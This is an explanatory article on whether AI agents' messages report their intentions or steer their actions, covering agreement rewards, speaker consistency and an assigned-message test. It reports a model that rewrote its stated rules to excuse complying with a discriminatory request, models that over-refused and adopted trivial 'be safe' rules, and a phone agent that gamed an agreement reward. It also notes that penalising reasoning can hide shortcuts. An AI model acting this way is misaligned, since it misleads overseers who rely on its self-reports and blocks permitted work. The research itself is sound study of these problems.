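# Agents that change their actions to match their earlier messages

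## Two ways for a message and an action to agree

An artificial agent that can send messages can announce what it is about to do. For example, a robot in a corridor might say "I will take the left door" and then go through it. Its message and action agree, so anyone who heard the message could have predicted the action. Researchers often read this agreement as a sign that agents are communicating, and some engineers now train for it directly by rewarding an agent when its message and action match. But the agreement can arise in two ways. The robot may have decided to take the left door and then said so, or it may have said "left" for no particular reason and then gone left to match its message.

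In this literature, an agent is any system that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a robot, a player in a simulated game, or a language model that operates software. Its policy is the rule that gives each available action a probability for each observation. In reinforcement learning, the agent also receives a reward, a number that scores how well it did, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. An agent that communicates has a policy for messages as well as one for actions, though both are often in the same neural network. Its intention is the action it is set to take when it sends the message. This use of the word doesn't imply that the agent has an inner life. A robot choosing between doors has an intention in this sense if its internal state already determines which door it will take unless it learns something new.

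### Reporting, conforming and common cause

Three causal arrangements can produce the same agreement:

- Reporting: intention → message, and intention → action.
- Conforming: message → action.
- Common cause: shared input → message, and shared input → action.

In reporting, the robot's planner first picks the left door, and the message policy then produces a message that matches. If the planner had picked the right door, the robot would have said "right". In conforming, the robot sends its message first and later chooses a door to match it, so if it had happened to say "right", it would have gone right. The message and the action can also agree because they share a common cause, without either depending on the other. For example, a lamp might hang over one of the doors, and training might have separately taught the robot to walk towards the lamp and to name the side it hangs on.

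The diagrams for reporting and common cause are both forks, but the two cases differ when something disturbs the action. If the robot's steering is retrained to avoid the lamp, the reporting robot says "right" when the lamp is on the left, because its message depends on its plan. The common-cause robot still names the side the lamp is on, so its message is now wrong every time about where it will go. The shared input can also be inside the agent. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) traced the agreement they saw in game-playing agents to network layers that fed both outputs.

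Both can happen at once. A robot might report a weak leaning to the left and then stick to the left more firmly because it said so. Reporting and conforming then both contribute to the agreement, and the only question is how much each contributes.

A similar distinction appears in work on self-driving cars, where some models write out their reasoning before they produce a path. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) counts such reasoning as mechanistically faithful only if the action depends on it. If someone overwrites the stated manoeuvre "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car's path must turn right, with no side channel through which the camera images could restore the original plan. The paper shows that, assuming a perfect judge of agreement, a model that meets this standard always produces text and a path that agree. Agreement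 does not show that a model meets the standard, because the model can compute its path without using the text, which is then only a rationalisation. The standard in effect requires conforming. A robot that reported a settled plan with perfect accuracy would not meet it, since changing its words would not change which door it chose, and whether that is a defect depends on the purpose of the words.

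### Why designers want messages that predict actions

People want messages that predict an agent's actions partly because they help with supervision. Lowe and colleagues mention detecting faults, assessing performance and building trust, all of which are easier if a person can tell from an agent's messages what it will do. Such messages also help agents coordinate. If one robot says it is heading left, a second can go right and avoid a jam.

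Such messages do not appear just because a channel exists. Most experiments use cheap talk, meaning messages that carry no penalty for sending and bind nobody. The sender may do something else, and the receiver may ignore the message. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) cites a 1982 result by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel that the amount of information cheap talk conveys depends on how closely the parties' interests align. It also cites several experiments in which self-interested learning agents did not use the channel effectively. Agents with identical interests can also fail to communicate. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) describes an equilibrium in which the speaker sends random symbols and the listener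 ignores them. The listener can learn nothing from random symbols, and the speaker has no reason to send meaningful ones while it is ignored. An extra reward for meaningful messages can move the agents out of this equilibrium.

### Two rewards for agreement

A correlation reward is any training reward that rises when an agent's messages and actions are statistically related. The simplest is the match bonus, which adds a fixed amount λ when the action is the one the message named:

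total reward = task reward + λ · 1[action = action named in the message]

The bracketed term equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Driving models provide real examples, in which the message is the model's written reasoning. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper on an NVIDIA driving model, a program turns the planned path into a series of simple manoeuvres, extracts the intended behaviour from the reasoning, and compares the two by fixed rules. The model receives 1 if they agree in both speed and steering, and 0 if they don't or if the program can't work out what the reasoning proposed. *STEER* (2026) presents a driving model that decides scene by scene whether to write out any reasoning. Its bonus is nearly identical, with a value of 1 if the stated speed trend and direction both match the path and 0 if not. When the model writes out its reasoning, this bonus has a weight of 0.1,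 against 0.8 for the quality of the driving and 0.1 for a valid format. *WorkDrive* (2026), on driving through roadworks, uses a graded version of the match bonus, which scores how well the declared manoeuvre fits the curvature of the path and multiplies the result by a format score.

The first two bonuses are almost the same function, although their designers wanted opposite things. Alpamayo-R1's stated aim is to make the model's actions follow its reasoning, which is conforming. STEER's is to keep the reasoning aligned with the final plan, which is closer to reporting. Each bonus takes a message and an action and returns 1 or 0, and nothing in it favours one aim over the other.

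A mutual-information reward pays for how much the message tells an observer about the action, whatever the symbols mean. On a single occasion, with message m and action a, it can take the form

log [ p(a | m) / p(a) ]

where p(a) is the overall probability of the action and p(a | m) its probability once the message is known. The reward is positive if the message made the action that followed more predictable, and negative if it pointed the observer the wrong way. Jaques and colleagues give this expression, the pointwise mutual information, for the actions of two different agents; the same formula serves for one agent's message and its own action. Eccles and colleagues trained speakers on a broader version, the mutual information between a message and the speaker's whole history of observations, past actions and messages. Under their reward a message can earn its keep by revealing what the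 speaker has seen, even if it reveals little about what the speaker will do next.

### Measuring agreement: speaker consistency

The average of the pointwise expression over many occasions is the mutual information between messages and actions. As a measurement on an agent's own messages and actions it goes by the name of speaker consistency. Lowe and colleagues write it as

SC = Σₐ Σₘ p(a, m) · log [ p(a, m) / ( p(a) p(m) ) ]

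where p(a, m) is the fraction of episodes in which message m and action a occur together. Suppose the robot makes 100 trips down the corridor:

| | Goes left | Goes right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says "left" | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Says "right" | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

If the robot's announcement and its choice of door were unrelated, each of the four cells would hold a quarter of the trips. The two cells where they agree each hold 0.40 of the trips and contribute 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.188. The two where they disagree each hold 0.10 and contribute 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.25) = −0.092. The four contributions sum to 0.193 nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. A perfectly informative message would give ln 2, or 0.693, so this robot's announcements remove about 28% of an observer's uncertainty about the door.

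Small changes to the table make the two rewards diverge. If we swap the rows, so that the robot says "left" and mostly goes right, speaker consistency remains 0.193, because an observer who has learned the code predicts as well as before. But the share of trips that earn the match bonus drops from 80% to 20%. If the robot instead says "left" and goes left on all 100 trips, it earns the match bonus every time, but its speaker consistency is zero because the message adds nothing to what an observer could already predict. The match bonus is the safer of the two for making messages readable to humans, since people will take "left" to mean left, but it also rewards messages that carry no new information.

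Neither reward registers direction. In the formula for speaker consistency, a and m can change places and the sum stays the same. Put in terms of uncertainty, where H stands for entropy,

SC = H(action) − H(action | message) = H(message) − H(message | action)

and for the table both differences come to 0.693 − 0.500. What the word reveals about the door equals what the door reveals about the word. Jaques and colleagues call mutual information an estimate of "symmetric bandwidth" and contrast it with a directed causal effect. Their own version of speaker consistency, which they scale to lie between 0 and 1, gives equal weight to how far the symbol settles the action and how far the action settles the symbol. Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Language*, a survey of 181 publications, use the name for the wider quantity with the speaker's whole history as well, and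 that is symmetric too.

Each of the three causal arrangements can generate the table exactly. In the reporting case, the robot plans to go left on half its trips, always carries out its plan, and names it correctly 80% of the time. In the conforming case, it says "left" or "right" at random with equal probability, then goes the way it said 80% of the time. In the common-cause case, the lamp hangs on either side equally often, and the message and the door each match the lamp on about 89% of trips, independently of each other, so they match one another on 80%. All three cases give the same expected counts, so no statistic computed from the table can distinguish them, however many trips are recorded, and someone has to intervene and change the message to tell them apart.

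### Signalling and listening

Lowe and colleagues divide communication into two parts that can occur separately. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages are statistically related to its observations or its actions. An agent shows positive listening if some message from another agent makes it behave differently than it would if the message were blanked out. Speaker consistency measures only signalling, so a robot can score the maximum even when nobody is there to receive its messages. In Lowe and colleagues' experiments, agents signalled to partners that hardly ever responded.

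A simple statistic can also fail to detect listening. Lowe and colleagues imagine a game in which one player always announces its action truthfully while the payoffs change at random every round. The other player's best reply depends on both the announcement and the payoffs, so that player makes each reply about half the time after either announcement. Although it takes every message into account, its replies look unrelated to the messages when averaged over rounds.

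An agent conforms when it listens to its own message, as a robot does when it goes left because it said "left". Showing this takes the same evidence as showing that it listens to another agent, namely that a different message leads to a different action. Even then, the communication may not be useful. Eccles and colleagues warn that most policies that score highest on signalling or listening do not earn much reward in the task itself.

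### The list and the basket

Elizabeth Anscombe gives an older example of two things that ought to agree in *Intention* (1957), in a passage that Frost (2012) quotes in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*. A man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows and writes down what he buys. If all goes well, the two lists are the same. If the man buys margarine when his own list says butter, the mistake is in what he did, but if he buys margarine and the detective writes down butter, the mistake is in the record. As Michael Thompson explains in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998), the detective repairs a mismatch by changing the list and the shopper by changing what is in the basket. This difference is usually called direction of fit.

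Direction of fit concerns whether the message or the action is at fault when the two differ, while the causal diagrams show which one was adjusted to match the other. The detective's list therefore need not be a case of reporting, nor the shopper's a case of conforming. The shopper presumably wanted butter before he wrote it down, so in the causal sense his list reports his intention, but a basket without butter is still his mistake. If the detective slipped a pack of butter into the basket to make his record correct, he would be making the action conform to the message, even though his job is to record what the shopper buys.

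Frost thinks the phrase "direction of fit" is misleading because it suggests a single relation that runs in two directions, and argues that Anscombe held no such theory. Frost reads her as distinguishing mistakes in judgment, which fall short of truth, from mistakes in performance, which fall short of success. This distinction suits the robot fairly well, because a false announcement and a wrong turn are different failures and need not be equally serious.

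A match bonus rewards an agent whenever its message and action agree, whether it changed the action to fit the message or the message to fit the action. Similarly, a shopper who wrote "butter" on a list but picked up margarine can make the list and basket match by going back for butter or by changing the list to "margarine".

Now suppose the robot says "left" and then finds a crowd behind the left door. It can go right, which makes its announcement false, or it can wait for the crowd to clear and go left as it said. If nobody heard the announcement, waiting wastes time. If a second robot heard it and is already coming through the right door from the other side, going right may cause a collision.

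## How a reward for agreement changes messages, actions or both

A match bonus λ gives the corridor robot a reason to wait for the crowd behind the left door to clear, even if nobody heard it say "left". Whether it waits or goes right depends on how λ compares with the penalty for waiting.

### Choosing the action after the message

Let Q(s, a) be the task value of action a in situation s, meaning the task reward the agent can expect if it takes a and does as well as it can afterwards. Let a* be the action with the highest task value, and m the action that the message named. Doing what it said earns the agent Q(s, m) + λ. The best it can do otherwise is Q(s, a*). An agent that maximises its total reward therefore conforms when

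Q(s, a*) − Q(s, m) < λ

The left-hand side is the task value the agent loses by keeping to its message. If going right at once is worth 10 and waiting for the left door is worth 7, the difference is 3, so the robot waits if λ is 4 and goes right if λ is 2. The loss is always less than λ, because the agent conforms only when the difference is below λ and otherwise takes a*, which loses no task value.

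This limit holds for one message and one action. Over a task with 200 announced moves, the losses can add up, but never to more than the bonuses the agent collects, since it could always have ignored the bonus and done the task as well as possible. A single move can then reduce task reward by more than λ if it makes later bonuses easy to earn, for instance by taking the robot down a longer but empty corridor where its announcements always come true. The limit also assumes that the agent's estimates are right. If a robot estimates that waiting will reduce task reward by 3 when the true reduction is 30, it will wait and lose 30.

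### Choosing the message

Before it sends anything, the agent has some information x, and it may learn more before it acts. For each message m, its expected total is

W(m) = E[ max( Q(s, m) + λ, Q(s, a*) ) | x ]

Inside the brackets is the better of two options, keeping to the message or breaking with it, and E averages over the situations s that may turn up. The agent sends the message with the highest W(m). (This assumes that nobody else reacts to the message. If somebody does, the task values depend on m too.)

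If the agent learns nothing between message and action, it already knows s when it sends the message. Naming a* and then taking it earns Q(s, a*) + λ, the highest possible total, because no action is worth more to the task than a* and no message can earn more than one bonus. So the agent names the action it would have taken anyway, and its task reward stays the same however large λ is. The bonus only makes the agent decide earlier. The robot has to compare the doors before it speaks, and afterwards it can compare them again or go where it said, with the same result.

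The size of λ starts to affect the message when the robot can learn something new between speaking and acting. Suppose the right door is always worth 8, while the left door is worth 10 on seven days out of ten and 0 on the other three. The robot finds out which kind of day it is only after speaking. With λ = 1, saying "left" has an expected total of 10.1 and saying "right" 9.7, so the robot says "left" but goes right on the bad days. With λ = 5, the totals are 12.9 and 13.0, so it says "right" and goes right every day, even when the left door is worth more. As the bonus grows, the robot switches from naming the action most likely to turn out best to naming the one with the highest average value, because it expects to keep to what it says.

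### Which side learning adjusts

These results describe an agent that has found its best policy. Training approaches that policy in small steps and may never reach it. The details of the training affect whether the agent changes its messages, its actions, or both.

An action policy can conform to a particular message only if it has access to that message. In the experiments of Eccles and colleagues, each agent's network receives the other agent's last symbol but not its own, so an agent has no direct way of following what it has just said. A language model, by contrast, produces its next words from text that includes what it has already written, unless someone deliberately hides the message. Messages and actions can also agree without this access if they have a common cause. Lowe and colleagues traced such agreement to shared layers, and it disappeared when they retrained their agents with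 separate networks for messages and actions.

Even if neither policy can see what the other has chosen, a match bonus can pull them together over the course of training. Let p be the probability that the robot goes left and q the probability that it says "left", with the two choices made independently. If the left door is worth Δ more than the right, the robot's expected reward, apart from a constant, is

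pΔ + λ[ pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) ]

The slope of this expression with respect to q is λ(2p − 1), so the messages shift towards whichever door the robot takes more often. The slope with respect to p is Δ + λ(2q − 1). The Δ term pushes the actions towards the better door, and the λ(2q − 1) term pushes them towards whichever door the robot names more often.

Suppose Δ = 0.5 and λ = 1, and early in training the robot goes left 60% of the time but says "left" only 10% of the time. The slope for the messages is +0.2, towards "left", while the slope for the actions is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, towards the right door. The robot ends up saying "left" and going left if the messages adapt faster, but if the actions adapt faster, it ends up saying "right" and going right, which earns 0.5 less.

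The robot can also get stuck there. Going left more often would gain 0.5 from the task but lose the bonus of 1, and saying "left" more often would lose the bonus without gaining any task reward. Only changing both policies at once would help, and an algorithm that improves each policy a little at a time will not find that change. So the robot can earn less from the task even if it learns nothing new between message and action. It can get stuck this way only if Δ is smaller than λ, so the loss is again less than λ.

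Early random messages can have a similar effect when the action policy sees them. At the start of training, the robot says "left" and "right" at random. Following the rule "go where you said" immediately earns the same bonus on every trip, while the difference between the doors may show up late and be hard to distinguish from noise. So the robot may learn to follow its messages before it learns anything about the doors.

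The effect then depends on how the message policy is rewarded. If it also receives the task reward, saying "left" now earns Δ more than saying "right", because the robot goes where it says. The message policy learns to choose the better door, so the decision moves to the message stage, as it would in an ideal agent. If the message policy receives only the match bonus, both messages earn λ and training favors neither. As long as Δ is below λ, the robot keeps going through randomly chosen doors and loses an average of Δ/2 in task reward. If Δ is above λ, the action policy eventually stops copying the message and takes the better door regardless. The message policy can then earn the bonus only by reporting the door the robot will take.

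### Sending the reward to one side

Designers can also decide which side moves. Many reinforcement learning algorithms work by policy gradient, which raises the probability of outputs that scored well and lowers the probability of those that scored badly. When one score depends on two outputs, the algorithm can apply it to either or both. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, write this out for language models that describe their own behaviour. With φ as the score for agreement, the direction of the update is

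( ∇ log p(behaviour) + ∇ log p(explanation) ) · φ

The first term changes what the model does, and the second changes what it says about itself. A method that keeps only one term trains only behaviour or only explanations. To train explanations, the method holds one sample of the model's behaviour fixed and scores several candidate explanations against it. To train behaviour, it holds one explanation fixed and scores several samples of behaviour against it.

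In their main experiment, they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to state how it handles a class of risky requests, and separately gave it a request from that class. Eight jurors, all the same model with different instructions, judged whether the response followed the stated rule. One request was to read applicants' personal statements for "cultural fit" and highlight minority candidates who might struggle. The untrained model's rule excluded content that promotes discrimination, yet the model offered to do the job. After behaviour training, it refused. After explanation training, it still complied, but its rule now banned only things like suicide instructions and recipes for explosives. Both trained versions received a perfect score for agreement.

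The overall results show the same split. Behaviour training cut the success rate of harmful requests on HarmBench, a standard test, from 15% to 0.5%. Explanation training made the model's rules much better predictors of its refusals. When a second model wrote requests that the first should refuse under its rules, the first refused 36% of them before training and 92% after. Behaviour training raised that figure only to 62%. A control run that rewarded responses the model judged it would endorse, without showing it any rule when judging, did slightly better than behaviour training. So the gain from behaviour training may not come from following the stated rule.

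The model in this experiment never saw its explanation when it responded, or its response when it explained. Behaviour training therefore changed the model's weights so that its actions moved towards the kind of rule it tends to state, as in the corridor example, where the message and door are chosen independently. This differs from conforming, where a different message on one occasion would lead to a different action on that occasion.

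A model can learn a good deal about its own behaviour while that behaviour barely changes. Pres and colleagues taught a model to imitate flips of 100 named coins with different biases, without ever telling it the odds for 50 of them. They then trained its statements about 40 of those 50 coins to predict its own flips. On the other ten, its stated odds matched its actual flips with an R² of 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than stating the average for every coin.

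Keeping behaviour fixed required an extra penalty for drift, because the same weights produce both messages and actions. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), training without such a penalty made models much better at predicting their own acquiescence, the tendency to agree, but also changed how acquiescent they were. A model's new self-description could therefore be more accurate about the model before training than after it. Jaques and colleagues rewarded messages for influencing other agents and trained the action policy only on the task, but their message and action policies also share a recurrent network, so an update to one can still disturb the other.

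A model can also maximise an agreement reward trivially, by claiming to refuse everything and then doing so. Pres and colleagues found that, without safeguards, their models often drifted towards stating that they follow the principle "be safe" whatever the request, which is hard to contradict and does not help predict what the model will do. They countered this by asking for specific criteria, using several jurors, and adding a reward against refusals that the stated rule did not require. Even so, behaviour training raised the refusal rate on harmless requests from 1% to 10%.

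### How a mutual-information reward distorts a trivial task

A match bonus costs nothing in a task where one action is always best, since the agent can name that action every time. A mutual-information reward can do harm even there. Suppose one action is worth 1 and the other 0, the situation never changes, and the message fully reveals which action the agent will take. If the agent takes the worse action with probability ε, it earns 1 − ε from the task. Since the message leaves no uncertainty about the action, the mutual information equals the entropy of the action,

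H(ε) = −ε ln ε − (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε)

With weight β on the information, the agent maximises

(1 − ε) + βH(ε)

The slope of this expression is −1 + β ln((1 − ε)/ε). Setting it to zero gives

ε = 1 / (1 + e^(1/β))

At β = 1 the agent takes the worse action 27% of the time, and at β = 0.5 it does so 12% of the time. These mistakes increase its total reward, which at β = 1 is 1.31, compared with 1 for an agent that always chooses correctly. The always-correct agent earns no information reward, like the robot that always says "left" and goes left. *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels* (2023) states the general limit that the mutual information between messages and actions cannot exceed the entropy of either.

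Unlike conforming, this effect has no threshold. Any positive β produces some mistakes because the entropy curve is infinitely steep near ε = 0, though there are very few when β is small (about 1 in 22,000 at β = 0.1). The same formula describes an agent with an entropy bonus, which engineers add to make agents explore, so in this task a reward meant to make an agent predictable from its messages acts as a reward for randomness.

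How much the reward distorts an agent's choices depends on the task. If the left door is better on half the trips and the right door on the other half, an agent that always chooses correctly already has the highest possible action entropy, so the reward doesn't distort its choices. The distortion is strongest where one action is nearly always right. Even in a task like the two doors, it returns in full if the designer computes the information separately for each situation, since the best action within a situation usually doesn't vary.

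*Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (2018) deliberately introduces a related trade-off. Its agents maximise task reward plus β times the information that their actions carry about their goal, given the current state. The agents send no messages, and the reward trains the action policy directly. An agent therefore gives up some task reward to make its goal easier to infer from its movements when β is positive, or to hide its goal when β is negative.

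### Eccles and colleagues' reward for speakers

The best-known reward for informative messages avoids most of this distortion because it applies to the message policy and doesn't involve the speaker's next action. Eccles and colleagues rewarded the mutual information between the message m and the speaker's history x, which equals H(m) − H(m | x). A speaker scores well if its messages vary a lot overall but little for any given history.

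Training directly on this quantity gave poor solutions. They suspected two causes. When a speaker always sends the same symbol in a given situation, the slope of the second term is infinite. And speakers with little randomness form separate islands, in that a speaker cannot move gradually from one symbol to another without passing through a stage where it mixes them. So they replaced the second term with a target. Writing w for a weight, their speakers maximise

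w · H(m) − ( H(m | x) − H_target )²

The target entropy was typically about half the maximum. In a game with five symbols, for instance, the target was 0.8 and the maximum was ln 5, about 1.6. With such a target, the speaker keeps some randomness and can still change its code. The exact target made little difference.

They tested this in two games. In the first, the speaker saw a handwritten digit and sent one of 20 symbols, and the listener saw a second digit and had to give the sum. Without communication, the listener could expect to be right about 10% of the time. In 50 runs with no extra reward, no pair of agents learned to use the channel. With the speaker's reward, agents learned to use it in 98% of runs, and those runs ended with nearly perfect scores. A separate reward for listeners, given for acting differently on different messages, led to success in 88% of runs. Rewarding the speaker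 for influencing the listener, as Jaques and colleagues had done, led to success in none.

The second game, Treasure Hunt, had four tunnels. One agent could find the treasure but not reach it, and the other could reach it but had to search. The agents counted as communicating if they scored above 13, the best result in 50 runs without a channel:

| Extra reward | Runs that passed 13 | Average final score |
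|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 12.45 |
| Speaker only | 84% | 14.22 |
| Listener only | 64% | 13.94 |
| Both | 94% | 15.14 |

The messages also affected the searching agent's actions. When Eccles and colleagues replaced the messages with a constant symbol that usually meant a particular tunnel, the searching agent in a typical run reached that tunnel in 36 steps on average, down from 101. But many pairs of agents settled on limited codes, such as reporting on only one tunnel.

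The reward worked well for getting communication started, but these results are little evidence of whether agents change their actions to fit their messages. In the digit game, the speaker's only action is its message. In Treasure Hunt, the useful messages were about where the treasure was, and the experiments did not check whether the finder's own movements depended on what it had said. *Emergent Communication with World Models* (Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky, 2020), a follow-up, also focuses on messages, with a speaker reward that favours those from which a decoder can reconstruct what the speaker saw.

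### Language-model agents

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 train language-model agents to make their actions agree with what they announce to others. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, record what existing models privately plan, what they announce and what they do, but do not train any models. Other studies do train models that talk to each other, but with different goals. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) rewards players for working out hidden roles and for swaying other players. The agents in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) negotiate in a social dilemma and learn from their own payoffs.

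Most existing training concerns agreement within a single model, as in the driving models that earn a bonus when their reasoning matches their path. *OS-Oracle* (2025) applies a match bonus to a model that judges whether another agent's step on a computer was correct. The model sometimes wrote reasons that supported a step but then judged the step wrong, so the training adds a reward of 1 when its reasons and verdict agree. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trains only what models report about themselves. The models learn to predict how an edit to the prompt would change their own behaviour, and they improve substantially. A penalty on what a model writes in its reasoning, which is different from a correlation reward, can hide the model's shortcuts without removing them.

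The clearest evidence on the size of the bonus comes from agents that operate a phone. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model that looks at the screen, writes a short thought and then taps, types or swipes. A set of rules checks whether the action fits the thought. They varied how much of the reward came from this check and how much from choosing the correct action. Both parts run from 0 to 1, so dividing the weight on agreement by the weight on correctness gives a rough equivalent of λ:

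| Share of reward from agreement | Equivalent λ | Success on ordinary steps | Success on trap steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 66.35% | 78.58% |
| 15% | 0.18 | 65.62% | 80.21% |
| 50% | 1 | 60.38% | 82.27% |
| 100% | no task reward | 5.66% | 77.40% |

On trap steps, the researchers altered the screen or the instruction so that the original action no longer made sense and the agent should back out. A small bonus for agreement improved results on these steps and lowered them only slightly on others. At an equivalent λ of 1, the bonus is worth as much as a fully correct action, so once the agent has written a mistaken thought, it never gets more reward by departing from it. The six-point fall on ordinary steps is consistent with this explanation, but Hu and colleagues suggest another, that a heavy weight on agreement biases the agent towards what works on trap steps.

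Without a task reward, the agent chose the right type of action on 98% of trap steps but only 6% of ordinary ones. The correct response to a trap in the data is always a system button, such as Back or Home. The agent had probably learned to press a system button on almost every step and write thoughts to match, like the robot that earns every bonus by always saying "left" and going left.

In a comparison using a standard training algorithm, adding the agreement reward at its usual weight raised the share of steps where thought and action were consistent from 72% to 83%. The consistency check uses the same rules as the reward. Because training updates the thought and the action together, the agent may have started to tap what its thoughts called for, or to write thoughts that fit the taps it would have made anyway.

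## How to test whether the message changed the action

In 2019, Lowe and colleagues faced the same problem with much simpler agents, whose messages predicted their actions for no obvious reason. They ran several controls to find out why. Together, these controls suggest what a test for conforming needs, though none was designed to detect it.

### Agreement as a by-product of training

The agents played matrix games, in which two players each choose an action and a table gives each player's reward for every combination of actions. In each round, one agent sent a symbol, the other saw it and replied with a symbol, and then both acted at the same time. Sending a symbol carried no penalty, and both agents could see both players' rewards. The agents learned with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method.

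When the reward tables stayed fixed, the agents didn't learn to communicate. In many games each agent settled on a single action, which left nothing for a message to predict. When Lowe and colleagues drew new random rewards for every round, the agents' messages began to agree with their actions. In games with two actions per player (2×2 games), speaker consistency was about 0.2 nats out of a possible 0.693, close to the corridor robot's 0.193. In a plot of one pair's policies, one agent seemed to be announcing its next move.

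They then trained new agents in three altered set-ups, with these results for speaker consistency:

| Set-up | 2×2 games | 4×4 games | 8×8 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Scrambled messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Untrained message layer | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

In the scrambled set-up, a random symbol replaced each message before either agent saw it, so the original message could not influence either agent's action. The sender's actions still agreed with its original messages about as much as before, so conforming cannot explain the agreement in these agents. The average reward in 2×2 games also hardly changed, from 1.43 to 1.42.

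In the next set-up, the layer that produces messages kept its random starting weights throughout training, so the agents could not learn to report their intentions. Most of the agreement between messages and actions remained. It nearly disappeared only when messages and actions came from separate networks, and even then some remained in the 4×4 games.

The shared layers produced this agreement because an agent's action layer can choose well only if the last shared layer separates situations by which action suits them. The message layer reads the same features, so even random weights tend to give different symbols to different actions. In a simplified case, suppose the last shared layer holds a single number, +1 when the agent will go left and −1 when it will go right. The message layer multiplies this number by a random weight for each of four symbols, say 0.7, −0.2, 0.3 and −0.9, and sends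 the symbol with the highest score. It sends the first symbol at +1 and the fourth at −1, so the symbol always matches the agent's next move, even though nothing selected the symbols to fit the actions. If someone swapped the two outputs of the action layer, the agent would make the opposite move but send the same symbol.

Lowe and colleagues also introduced a causal measure. For each game, they tried every possible message from one agent and calculated how much the other agent's action probabilities changed. In 89% of 2×2 games, the result was within 2% of the value for no effect. This measures listening, so it uses only the other agent's action probabilities and cannot detect whether the sender conforms to its own message. However, their agents saw their own messages before acting, so the same calculation could have used the sender's action probabilities instead.

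One of their controls comes closer to testing whether agents choose actions to match their earlier messages. When agents sent random messages, speaker consistency in 2×2 games fell to 0.001. An agent that followed its own messages would have followed the random ones too, provided it could see them, and speaker consistency would have stayed high.

Researchers have continued to use agreement between messages and actions as a measure of signalling. In *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier to predict an agent's action from its own message, and treated high accuracy as a sign of strong signalling. Their agent uses one encoder for both the message and the action, and its action policy also receives the scores from which it picked the message. The accuracy could therefore reflect a common cause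 of the message and action, the agent conforming to its message, or both. In their 2024 survey, Peters and colleagues still call speaker consistency a valuable metric, and it is useful for testing whether messages predict actions.

### The assigned-message test

To find out whether a message changes the sender's action, an experimenter can replace the message with one the agent did not choose. The experimenter puts the agent in a known situation, picks a message m at random, places it where the agent's own message would be, and records the action a. The same situation also has to be run with no message, because the agent might have taken the named action anyway. The effect of the message is then

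effect = P(a = m | m assigned) − P(a = m | no message)

Here is an example with invented numbers. The corridor robot tends to walk towards the lamp, which again hangs over either door equally often. When the lamp is on the left, the robot behaves as follows, and when it is on the right, the figures are mirrored:

| Lamp on the left | Goes left | Goes right |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 80% | 20% |
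| Assigned "left" | 86% | 14% |
| Assigned "right" | 74% | 26% |

Each message has an effect of 6 percentage points, from 80% to 86% for "left" and from 20% to 26% for "right".

Now suppose that when the robot chooses its own messages, it names the side the lamp is on 90% of the time, and nothing else about its leaning affects what it says. Its messages and actions then agree on 0.9 × 86% + 0.1 × 26% = 80% of trips. If its messages had no effect on its actions, they would still agree on 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%. Following the message therefore adds only 6 percentage points to the agreement an observer sees.

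The conforming and reporting robots described earlier also show 80% agreement, but the conforming robot has a baseline of 50% and an effect of 30 points, while the reporting robot has an effect of zero.

A small effect takes many trials to detect. With 100 trips in each condition, the standard error of the difference between 80% and 86% is about 5 points, so the experimenter could easily miss the difference. About 310 trips per condition would bring the standard error down to 3 points. Effects can also cancel out if the experimenter averages over situations, for example when an agent follows its message in easy situations and does the opposite in hard ones. For a similar reason, Lowe and colleagues calculated their causal measure separately for each game.

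The experimenter also has to control who else receives the message. If a second robot hears "left" and moves towards the right door, the first robot may go left only to avoid a collision. It might have responded to that movement in the same way even if it had said nothing. To isolate the message's effect on the sender, the experimenter can show the assigned message only to the sender and keep everyone else's behaviour fixed.

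### Problems with assigned and missing messages

An agent may treat an assigned message differently from one it chose. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted text into language models' side of a conversation, including complete earlier answers that the models had not written. When the inserted text stated a preference opposite to the model's usual one, the model often went back to its usual preference. When asked whether the text was its own, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly disowned 9–35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never disowned text it had written. So if a model ignores an assigned message, it may not follow its messages in general, or it may not have treated this one as its own.

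An unfamiliar message can also make an agent's behaviour more random. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), by G. and Lindsey, reports that language models trained as assistants are much less uncertain about the next word when continuing their own text than when continuing text from elsewhere. Inserting an opening on a different topic from the one the model was set to discuss also increased its uncertainty. In the assigned-message test, extra randomness could be mistaken for conforming. If the corridor robot has a 20% chance of going right, a confusing message could raise that to 26% even if the robot ignored its content. But randomness would lower the 80% chance of going left, whatever the message. Randomness alone therefore can't explain the invented example, in which the message "left" raises that chance to 86%.

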